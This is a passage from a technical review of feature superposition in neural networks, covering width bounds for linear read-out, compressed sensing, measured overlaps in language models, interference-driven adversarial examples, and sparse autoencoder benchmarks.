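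Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions a layer needs for both properties to hold, if a designer may choose all the $a_i$ and $b_i$ freely. For a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, they prove that a width of order

$$k^2 \log m$$

is enough, and that the width must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

"Of order" means the formulas omit constant factors. The width grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width.

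**The upper bound** uses each feature direction as its own read-out direction. The earlier limit of $k\mu$ on the error then means that $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ is small enough, and the count of nearly perpendicular random directions gives the width:

$$d = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2\ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right) = \frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that a random draw of the directions fails.

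**The lower bound** is harder to prove because it must also cover read-out directions that differ from the feature directions. The proof examines the $m \times m$ matrix of products $b_i \cdot a_j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, or the read-outs would misjudge features that occur alone. Its rank is at most $d$, because the vectors have only $d$ coordinates. The argument then has four steps:

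1. Alon's theorem says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed $\varepsilon/k$ in size. This holds for any group of $m/(4k+1)$ features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes.
2. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that there must then be many interfering pairs. Sharing them out among the $m$ read-outs leaves at least one read-out that picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ from each of $2k$ other features.
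3. At least $k$ of those contributions have the same sign.
4. An input in which exactly these $k$ features are active gives a reading that is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption that the read-out works on every input.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the order of the lower bound. Their proof uses features that are either present or absent and requires only that some threshold separate the two cases. A ReLU never makes the smaller of two readings the larger, so it cannot separate the readings for "present" and "absent" if they already overlap.

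This result is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension because the two measure different things. The ReLU in that example lowers the average error by removing the errors on inputs with one active feature. It does not help when both features are active, because the activation is then zero and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

### Non-linear recovery

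Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of values from fewer measurements than the list has entries. In 2006, Candès, Tao, Donoho and others showed that a width of order

$$k \log\frac{m}{k}$$

is enough if the decoder may be non-linear. One such decoder, basis pursuit, considers every set of values that would produce the observed activation and chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, it recovers every input with at most $k$ active features exactly.

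Directions are suitable if they roughly preserve the length of every combination of $2k$ features, which random directions do with high probability. Two different inputs with $k$ active features each differ in at most $2k$ features, so suitable directions give them different activations.

In the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, the values $(2, 1, 0)$ produced the activation $(1.5, 0.87)$, and the ReLU encoder missed the second feature. The non-negative values that produce this activation are $(2+t,\, 1+t,\, t)$ for any $t \ge 0$. Their sum is smallest at $t = 0$, so basis pursuit restricted to non-negative values recovers the original values. It succeeds because it solves for all the features together, whereas an encoder computes each reading separately.

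Nonlinear decoding requires solving an optimisation problem for every activation, while a neuron in the next layer takes one dot product. A network or researcher must therefore do more computation to reduce the number of dimensions needed by almost a factor of $k$.

### What happens on ordinary inputs

The lower bound of Garg and colleagues depends on an input that activates exactly the features that interfere most with reading out one feature. Most inputs don't activate such a combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, therefore fixes the set of active features before drawing the feature directions at random.

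Each feature direction again serves as its own read-out direction. Random overlaps have variance $1/d$, so with $k$ active features of size at most 1, the interference with any one feature has a typical size of at most $\sqrt{k/d}$. Vompa shows that

$$\Pr(\text{error on feature } i \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\varepsilon^2}{2k}\right).$$

Adding up this probability over all $m$ features and requiring the total to be at most $\delta$ gives

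$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The width must grow with the square of the error. The worst-case error grows like $k$, which requires a width proportional to $k^2$, but the typical error grows only like $\sqrt{k}$, so a width proportional to $k$ is enough for the typical case.

This formula allots the entire tolerance to interference. If the designer reserves half of it for noise, the required width quadruples.

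### A million features, fifty of them active

Suppose there is no noise, and let $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, $k = 50$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$. An error below 0.5 is just small enough for a threshold to separate present features (1) from absent ones (0).

The worst-case construction needs overlaps of at most $0.5/50 = 0.01$, so

$$d = \frac{2}{0.01^2}\,(27.63 + 4.61) \approx 644{,}700.$$

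The bound for a fixed active set gives

$$d = \frac{2 \times 50}{0.5^2}\,\ln(2 \times 10^8) = 400 \times 19.11 \approx 7{,}650.$$

| Approach | Dimensions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A separate dimension for each feature | 1,000,000 | No interference |
| Worst-case construction | 644,700 | Every input with up to 50 active features |
| Bound for a fixed active set | 7,650 | Any one active set, with 99% probability |

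For compressed sensing, $k\ln(m/k)$ is about 495. No one has shown that this width is sufficient, because the exact constant is not known in general, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes.

Both calculations assume that the activation is exactly a sum of feature directions, that feature values lie between $-1$ and $1$, and that the directions are random. But the 1% failure probability means something different in each. In the worst-case construction, it is the chance that the draw of directions fails; if the draw succeeds, no allowed input can cause a failure. In Vompa's bound, it applies to each active set separately, so up to 1% of active sets can be expected to produce at least one reading that is wrong by 0.5 or more.

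The worst-case figure is also larger than necessary. Extending Vompa's calculation to every active set requires covering about $3 \times 10^{235}$ sets, each with $2^{50}$ patterns of signs. Adding the logarithms of these numbers, 542 and 35, to the 19 in the formula gives a width of $400 \times 596$, or about 238,000. The extra factor of $k$ comes from requiring the width to work for all the sets at once, because the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly proportional to $k$.

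The lower bound has an unspecified constant, so it is unclear how much lower the worst-case width could go. The main theorem of Garg and colleagues also requires a tolerance above about 0.79 for these values of $m$ and $k$, but their version for present-or-absent features covers the case.

Linear readout from a layer with 7,650 dimensions would still fail on some inputs. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by 0.011. Among a million features, the 50 with the largest positive overlaps with a given feature's direction average roughly four times as much. If exactly those 50 were active, the given feature would have a reading of about 2.4 despite being absent. A random set of 50 features would almost never produce a reading close to this, but someone searching for an input that causes a false positive might find one. Vompa cites Stevinson and colleagues (2025), who connect adversarial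 attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) to interference between features.

Vompa's guarantee therefore holds for ordinary inputs, while Garg and colleagues' holds for even the worst ones. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, like Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, the same formulas allow 26 active features for ordinary inputs but only 3 if the guarantee must hold for all inputs.

Even for ordinary inputs, the result assumes random directions, which are independent of which features occur together. Training may violate this assumption by arranging the network's directions around those combinations. Vompa acknowledges that nothing guarantees random directions in a real model and that the connection to language models is speculative.

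The arrangement can make ordinary inputs easier to read. In an example from Prieto and colleagues, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so each can help to reconstruct the other. Suppose both have the direction 0.71 in a single dimension. When both are present with value 1, the activation is 1.41, and multiplying it by 0.71 gives the correct reading of 1 for each. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference. If "Christmas" appears without "December", as in Vompa's example "Christmas in July", both readings are 0.5. A read-out that relies on familiar combinations may therefore work very well on average but fail on unusual text.

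### Detecting a feature and measuring its value

In the worked case, with 7,650 dimensions and a million independent features, the limit of $d/m$ means that a linear read-out can explain less than 1% of the variance on average. Yet a threshold on the same read-out almost always separates present features from absent ones, which appears to contradict the limit.

This happens because each feature is so rare. If all features are equally common, each is active on 0.005% of inputs and has a variance of about 0.00005. Interference adds a typical error of 0.08 to its reading on every input, which corresponds to a variance of 0.0065, about 130 times the feature's own. An error of 0.08 on an absent feature is harmless when the test is whether the reading exceeds 0.5, but a squared-error score adds up a million such errors.

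A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets nearly all of those readings to zero. Only the errors on the 50 active features remain, and the read-out then explains about 99% of the variance. The non-linear step can be essential for reconstructing activations even though it doesn't change the order of the worst-case bound.

A low $R^2$ for a linear probe is thus weak evidence that a rare feature is missing. A probe that detects a feature reliably may still measure its strength poorly, especially if the feature is often faint. For example, a tolerance of 0.5 allows an error larger than the entire value of a feature at 0.3.

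### Feature directions that overlap strongly

The upper bound uses small overlaps between feature directions, but linear read-out doesn't require them. What matters is the product $b_i \cdot a_j$, the response of one feature's read-out to another feature. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". In numbers, let

$$a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0), \qquad a_{\text{happy}} = (0.8, 0.6).$$

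Their overlap is 0.8. The read-out directions

$$b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -1.33), \qquad b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1.67)$$

are each perpendicular to the other feature's direction. A text about a cat that is mildly happy, with values 1 and 0.5, has the activation $(1.4, 0.3)$.

| Feature | True value | Reading along its own feature direction | Reading along its read-out direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
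| Happy | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Two features in two dimensions are not in superposition, so perfect read-out is no surprise. Proposition 9 of Garg and colleagues extends the idea to exponentially many features. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and two further vectors $a^*$ and $b^*$. Then set

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

All the feature directions now share a large component along $a^*$, and all the read-out directions share one along $b^*$. If $a^*$ and $b^*$ lie in two extra dimensions, perpendicular to each other and to every $c_i$, the shared components add nothing to the dot products between read-outs and features. Then $b_i \cdot a_j = c_i \cdot c_j$, so the interference is the same as for the original vectors. With $\lambda = 3$, this holds even though every pair of feature directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.9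 and each feature direction has a similarity of only 0.1 with its own read-out.

Bounded interference, as defined at the start, therefore guarantees linear read-out if $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon/k$, but linear read-out is also possible without it. In the earlier example, the component of length 0.32 that all directions shared was harmful only because the read-out directions shared it too.

A trained autoencoder often has different encoder and decoder directions for the same latent, and researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's true direction. Proposition 9 also bears on this question, and Garg and colleagues answer that a feature can have one direction for storage and another for read-out.

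Strongly overlapping directions have a cost, because they require longer vectors. In the cat example, each read-out direction has length 1.67, so noise along it grows by the same factor. Proposition 11 shows what happens if no $a_i$ or $b_i$ may be longer than $\gamma$. The cosine similarity between a feature direction and its read-out must then be at least

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}.$$

If the vectors have unit length and the tolerance is 0.01, a feature's storage and read-out directions have a similarity of at least 0.99, and the directions of two different features have a similarity of at most about 0.15. If the vectors may have length 1.2, the minimum falls to 0.69 and the maximum rises to 0.74. At unit length, as the tolerance approaches zero, each feature's storage and read-out directions become identical and the directions of different features become perpendicular.

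The proposition constrains the geometry only when the tolerance is small. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, as in the worked case, it puts no useful limit on how much two feature directions overlap, even when the vectors have unit length. An experimenter who finds large overlaps therefore needs to examine the read-outs before concluding that interference is large.

### Storing features and computing with them

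A network must also compute new features from the ones it stores. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that this takes much more width than storing them. One task it studies is computing many pairwise ANDs, such as "in French and about law", with both the inputs and the results in superposition. Another is permuting features, so that activating one feature's direction in the input activates a different feature's direction in the output.

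The permutation task shows where the extra cost comes from. There are $m!$ ways to permute $m$ features, and the parameters must specify which one the network implements. That takes $\log_2(m!)$ bits, which is of order $m\log m$. A fixed number of $n \times n$ weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, hold only of order $n^2$ bits. So the width $n$ must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{m \log m}.$$

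The table compares the two requirements when only one feature is active at a time. The storage column uses the worst-case construction with the same tolerance and failure probability as before. The computation column is for one square matrix of 16-bit weights.

| Number of features | Width sufficient for storage | Minimum width for computing any permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 258 | about 1,080 |
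| 1 billion | 368 | about 42,200 |

Increasing the number of features a thousandfold adds 110 dimensions to the width needed for storage but multiplies the width needed for computation by almost 40. Adler and Shavit prove that the lower bound has the same order even if the network may err on some fraction of the inputs. They also construct a network that computes $m'$ pairwise ANDs with width of order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$, which is close to the lower bound.

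The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family by changing its parameters. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not limit a particular function, which may have a short description. They cite a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that makes all of the roughly $m^2/2$ pairwise ANDs of $m$ features readable with a width of order $\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is relevant to language models because they have to learn many arbitrary associations, such as the capital of each country. However, nobody has shown that their tasks meet its assumptions.

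The construction is also of little help in understanding inputs with many active features. Adler and Shavit's basic version allows two active features per input. The general version allows $k$, but it multiplies the network size by a factor of order $k\,2^k \log m$, and $2^k$ alone is about $10^{15}$ when $k = 50$.

When a computation has several steps, interference from one step can also contaminate the next. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts two ways of handling this. Hänni and colleagues keep approximate linear readings and add error-correcting layers, which lets a network of width $d$ simulate a circuit of width about $d^{3/2}$. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage and get a capacity of nearly $d^2$. Shi and colleagues caution that the two results concern different tasks and resources, so the thresholds may not explain the difference.

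Hänni and colleagues also show that suitable MLPs with random weights make every pairwise AND of their input features readable by a linear map. A probe that detects "in French and about law" in a trained model may therefore be detecting a by-product of the architecture rather than something the model learned to compute.

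## How large interference is in trained models

To calculate reading errors in a real language model with the previous section's formulas, we need to measure the overlaps between its features. Shi and colleagues note that researchers have to estimate a trained network's features from its activations or weights. Any overlap they measure is therefore between estimates of the true directions.

### Substitutes for the true directions

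The decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder are the most obvious substitute for the model's true feature directions. But if the autoencoder splits one feature among several latents, it adds large overlaps that don't reflect interference between features, and if it misses a feature, that feature's overlaps are missing too. Small overlaps may also be left over from the autoencoder's random initialisation. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from initialisation scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

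Measuring with probes introduces a different bias, because a probe gives a read-out direction $b_i$ instead of a feature direction $a_i$. In the earlier example, the feature directions for "cat" and "happy" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but their read-out directions have a cosine similarity of $-0.8$, so estimating the features' similarity from probes would give the wrong sign.

The third substitute is the set of vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next token. These are part of the model's weights, so researchers can measure them exactly. But a feature such as "is in French" has no token of its own, and the vectors describe only the model's last step.

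Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, summarise the overlaps in a set of directions by the mean maximum absolute cosine similarity:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,\max_{j \ne i}\,|a_i \cdot a_j|.$$

It finds each feature's closest neighbour and averages over features, whereas $\mu$ records only the worst pair of all. For random directions $\rho$ is about $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$. (The approximation printed in the paper lacks the 2, but the paper's own numbers require it.)

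Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark consists of artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, for which $\rho$ is about 0.15. For the same number of random directions, Cai and colleagues' formula gives a $\mu$ of about 0.22. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Google's Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much as those in the benchmark. They calculated this for an assumed number of random directions and did not measure how Gemma's features are arranged.

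In the benchmark, where the features are known, linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached a mean F1 score of 0.974 with 34 features active on average. A score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Common features therefore remain easy to detect at this level of overlap, at least for a probe trained on correct labels.

$\rho$ does not depend on how often two features are active together. Suppose a feature's closest neighbour overlaps it by 0.3 and has value 1 when present. If the neighbour occurs on one input in 1,000, it adds an average squared error of $0.3^2 \times 0.001 = 0.00009$ to the feature's reading. If it occurs on half of all inputs, it adds 0.045, which is 500 times as much, although $\rho$ is the same in both cases. $\rho$ also does not depend on the sign of the overlap or on any neighbour except the closest.

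### Token vectors and scaling laws

The clearest measurement of interference in language models comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). They studied models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They rescaled each model's token vectors to length 1 and averaged the squared overlap over pairs of tokens. This average fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$ as the width $d$ grew, but the data were noisy and the paper does not fit a line to them.

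Random directions have a mean squared overlap of $1/d$. By the counting argument behind the Welch bound, the mean for any arrangement must be at least the square of that bound. For Llama 3 8B, which has more than 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 97% of the value for random directions, so training could hardly push the mean below chance. The trend therefore shows that token vectors don't crowd together much more as models grow, but it doesn't show that training spreads them out.

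The average squared overlap can also be small when some pairs of vectors are close. With 128,000 random token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps of one vector with all the others add up to about 31. If every token also had ten close relatives, such as its plural or capitalised form, with overlaps of 0.5, they would add 2.5 to this sum. The average would rise by only 8%, while $\mu$ would be at least 0.5.

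The model's predictions also don't determine these angles, as shown in the discussion of word pairs, so the overlaps affect the loss only in combination with the model's activations.

Liu and colleagues used the trend to explain a scaling law, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model gets larger. They adapted the toy network of Elhage and colleagues so that some features occurred much more often than others. When nearly every feature had a direction in the network, the squared error came mainly from interference and was roughly proportional to $1/d$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the network represented only the most common features, the loss depended much more on how the frequencies fell off.

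They then fitted the losses of the real language models with

$$L = L_0 + \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}},$$

using a separate $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test text. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, so doubling the width would cut the second term by about 47%. From published results for the Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$. Both are close to the 1 that their account predicts.

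This is suggestive, but other explanations could produce an exponent near 1. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues expect processing in those layers to account for part of the loss. They also mention an earlier theory in which the loss falls as $1/d$ because more units average out noise. A stronger test would change the overlaps in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed. Liu and colleagues did this only in the toy network.

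In the toy network, the directions of common features had small overlaps, with an average square close to the Welch limit. Rarer features had larger overlaps, and in some settings their average squared overlap was around 1. No small $\mu$ could bound the interference in such a network, yet its loss stayed low because the features with large overlaps rarely occurred. Word frequencies in real text are just as uneven, so training a language model similarly favors keeping overlaps small for common features more than for rare ones.

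### Connections that exist only because directions overlap

Overlap also complicates reading a model's weights. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads feature $i$ with the weight vector $w = a_i$. Its connection to any other feature $j$ is then

$$w \cdot a_j = a_i \cdot a_j,$$

which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied such connections under the name interference weights. They exist only because directions overlap, and the network may have no use for them.

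If a million features had random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 1,400 of them would have a connection stronger than 0.05 to a neuron that reads only one feature. A useful connection of strength 0.05 would look the same. Joint activity can help separate useful connections from interference, because a connection has no effect on the output if its feature is never active when the neuron is near its threshold. But discarding connections on this basis will also remove useful ones that matter only on rare inputs.

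### When overlap helps the read-out

Interference can help when features occur together, as in the earlier example of "December" and "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues argue that this matters for real text, where features are correlated.

A case with two features and one dimension shows when sharing a dimension reduces error. Each feature is 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 otherwise, and the network reads each feature with the same vector that stores it. The network could store both features in the same direction, as it might for "December" and "Christmas". Each reading is then $(z_1 + z_2)/2$, which is correct unless exactly one feature is present. It could also store them in opposite directions and apply a ReLU to each reading, which is wrong only when both are present. Finally, it could store only one feature and always output the average value of the other. If both features occur together with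 probability $q$, the expected total squared errors of these three options are $0.1 - q$, $2q$ and $0.09$, respectively.

| Both present | Chance of feature 2 if feature 1 is present | Same direction | Opposite directions | Keep one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% (independent) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 3% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 9% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

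Any positive correlation makes the shared direction better than dropping a feature. Once either feature accompanies the other more than a third of the time, the shared direction also beats the opposite pair. It also needs smaller weights, since the squared lengths of its two vectors add up to 1, while those of the opposite pair add up to 2. More generally, according to Prieto and colleagues, filtering out interference takes a total squared length of about the number of features, whereas exploiting correlations takes only the number of dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours shared directions.

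To test this on realistic correlations, they used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training examples records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A small ReLU network, built like the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, compresses this list into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. The features are known because they are the words.

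With 200 dimensions, the word vectors clustered by meaning, into groups such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training included weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. The same circle is present in the counts of which words appear together in the text, where January appears more often with February and December than with August. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though no two months had perpendicular directions.

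The clearest case of helpful interference was the word "Beatles". The network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. On real text, the $R^2$ for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames was above 0.5. Related words raised the reading of "Beatles", and this context improved the reconstruction compared with the word alone in 81% of the validation examples that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset filtered out the harmful interference by suppressing the false reading.

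Which mechanism dominates depends on the network's width and on how frequent the features are. In an artificial test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, a ReLU network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it used opposite pairs, and with 12 it made all the directions perpendicular. In one network with 800 dimensions, using an $R^2$ of 0.5 as the threshold for recovery, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear one.

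These networks just reconstruct unordered lists of words, so the results show only that correlations can produce the clusters and circles seen in language models. Prieto and colleagues also describe a network that learns addition on a clock face and forms a circle even when no two numbers are correlated in the data, because it computes with the sine and cosine of an angle. A circle in a language model is therefore not enough to show helpful interference.

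### When overlap does harm

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Interference could make adversarial examples possible, because an attacker could change many overlapping features by tiny amounts, each in the direction that pushes the model toward the wrong class.

Suppose features are as crowded as Llama 3 8B's token vectors, so that one feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to about 30. An attacker who can raise or lower every other feature could then shift that feature's reading by 1 with a change of total length $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.18. Spread over 128,000 features, this is typically 0.0005 per feature. A random change of the same length would shift the reading by about 0.003.

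Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small networks. Each input contains evidence for several classes. The network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then has to name the class with the most. To turn an input of class $s$ into an apparent member of class $t$, their theory predicts that the best attack changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

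$$a_i \cdot (a_t - a_s).$$

Attacks found by an ordinary search matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored them along perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

How a network arranged the classes also determined whether an attack on it worked on another network. With independent data, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred.

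They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. The class directions in these classifiers are known exactly, so they could measure the overlaps directly. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, alongside the mean overlap for random directions. The last column shows how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target.

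| Width of the narrow layer | Mean absolute overlap | Random directions | Correlation with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The average overlap was only slightly below chance, but the arrangement was far from random. Separately trained classifiers developed similar patterns, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. Average overlap is therefore a poor guide to which features interfere.

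Attacks still succeeded at a width of 100, which was enough for every class to have its own perpendicular direction. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples. Overlaps can also correlate with attacks without a deliberately narrow layer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

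Stevinson and colleagues' small networks seem to contradict the word experiments on one point. When classes occurred in pairs, training set the paired directions at right angles instead of bringing them together. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A network that must determine which of two classes has more evidence cannot represent them with a shared direction, whereas a network that reconstructs a list of words can use the presence of one word as evidence for another. Language models have to do both, since "December" and "Christmas" predict each other's presence but also predict different next words.

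Gorton and Lewis (2025) claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how rare the features were. The networks generally became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension, but vulnerability dropped sharply where features formed opposite pairs.

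They also tested the reverse direction by training networks on adversarial examples. The resulting networks represented fewer features per dimension. In a comparison of one ordinary network and one robust network, mean interference was about twice as high in the ordinary one.

Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders instead. At the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed activations from robust versions of the classifier more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possibility is that robust training confines activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less.

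None of these experiments used a language model. The closest parallel in a language model is the output layer, which also has far more classes (tokens) than dimensions. But an attacker who can change only text has to replace whole tokens, and cannot adjust thousands of features independently by 0.0005. Someone who can edit the activations directly comes closer to being able to do that. For features in the middle layers, Stevinson and colleagues say the analysis would first need probes or dictionaries to find the directions, which brings back the problem of substitutes.

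### Weighting overlap by joint activity

A small bound $\mu$ on the overlap between every pair of features probably doesn't describe a trained model. In the toy network of Liu and colleagues, rare features overlap heavily while adding little to the loss. In the word experiments, training gives correlated features overlapping directions because this improves the read-out. The opposite pairs of Gorton and Lewis have the largest possible overlaps and are comparatively hard to attack. A $\mu$ large enough to cover these cases would not guarantee any limit on reading errors.

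A more useful bound would limit the read-out error on the inputs that a model actually receives. Let $e_{ij} = b_i \cdot a_j$ for two different features, and let $e_{ii} = b_i \cdot a_i - 1$. The average squared error for feature $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b_i \cdot x - z_i)^2\big] = \sum_{j,\,l} e_{ij}\,e_{il}\;\mathbb{E}[z_j z_l].$$

The last factor, the weight for joint activity, is large when features $j$ and $l$ are often strongly active together and small when either is rare. For the shared direction in the two-feature example, feature 1 has $e_{11} = -0.5$ and $e_{12} = 0.5$, which gives $0.5(0.1 - q)$. Adding the same amount for feature 2 gives $0.1 - q$, as in the table. Unlike $\mu$ and $\rho$, the formula can therefore represent helpful overlap as a gain. For an opposite pair, one would have to calculate the error after the ReLU.

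Vompa separates interference on present features from interference on absent ones. The two need separate averages because a rare feature is absent from almost every input, so its errors when present would hardly affect an overall average. Vompa also reports that the values of active features fall off steeply in language models, so a few strong features may cause most of the interference on weak ones.

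The weighted bound fits the toy and image results better, but it is a weaker safety guarantee because it describes average behaviour on familiar data. An auditor who expects deliberately chosen inputs would still need a worst-case bound.

To decide between the two bounds, an experimenter could choose a few hundred properties of text that people can label reliably. The experimenter could estimate each property's feature direction from pairs of texts that differ only in that property, and get the read-out from probes or the next layer's weights. Labels on ordinary text would show how often each pair of properties occurs together. The experimenter could then add one feature's direction to activations from texts that lack the feature, and check whether the readings of the other features change as the overlaps predict.

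If even the largest overlaps were no bigger than those of random directions, and were unrelated to which properties occur together, a single $\mu$ would describe the model well enough. If large overlaps were common but mostly between properties that rarely occur together or that help to predict each other, the weighted bound would describe it better. Repeating the test on unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July, would show how much of the accuracy depends on familiar text.

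## Whether the failures of sparse autoencoders count against the assumptions

A sparse autoencoder may return poor latents even if the overlaps in a trained model are harmless. Poor latents have three possible explanations. The assumptions may be false. They may be true but fit several dictionaries equally well, so the data can't identify the one the network uses. Or they may be true and determine a single dictionary, but the autoencoder fails to find it because of its encoder or its training.

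More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which three features are all active and their directions are 120 degrees apart, the arrangement used above.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sparsest non-negative values that give the same activation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
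| Output of an encoder that uses the true directions | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first two rows occurs because the example breaks the assumptions, with every feature active and large overlaps. As before, subtracting the same amount from all three values leaves the activation unchanged, so no method that favors sparse codes could recover the true values, whatever encoder it used. The encoder causes the gap between the last two rows.

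A failure is evidence against the assumptions only if it is less likely when they are true than when they are false. Researchers can check this by generating artificial activations that satisfy the assumptions and seeing whether sparse autoencoders fail on them too.

### Recovering a dictionary that is known in advance

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, every activation is a sum of fixed directions plus a constant offset. The features are correlated, and 10,880 of the 16,384 belong to hierarchies in which a feature such as a dog breed can be active only when "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder on 200 million activations each. They matched each latent with the feature whose direction it most resembled and checked whether the two were active on the same inputs.

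The best autoencoders reached an F1 score of about 0.88, below the 0.974 that linear probes reached on the most common features. The comparison is not exact, because the latents may not have matched the same features as the probes, and the probes had the advantage of being trained with labels.

The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect dictionaries for language models to be too small as well. But with too few latents, mixing several features in one latent can lower the reconstruction error. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the size of the dictionary, and a better encoder would not remove that part.

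Tang and colleagues' Linear Representation Bench has no such shortage, since it provides 16,000 latents for its 1,000 features. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's read-out direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the feature's direction.

| Autoencoder | Features recovered | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK (Top-k applied across a batch of inputs) | 84.8% | 0.981 |
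| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 |

Among 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.15, so the last two autoencoders did little better than chance. False assumptions cannot explain their poor results, because the assumptions held for every method. The data also contained enough information for the Top-k autoencoder to find most of the features.

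The zeros probably reflect how Tang and colleagues trained these two autoencoders more than the ReLU and JumpReLU architectures themselves. In tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, JumpReLU did about as well as BatchTopK, and the standard ReLU autoencoder matched the true directions best when feature strengths varied widely. The same architecture can look like a complete failure or one of the better methods, depending on the data and settings.

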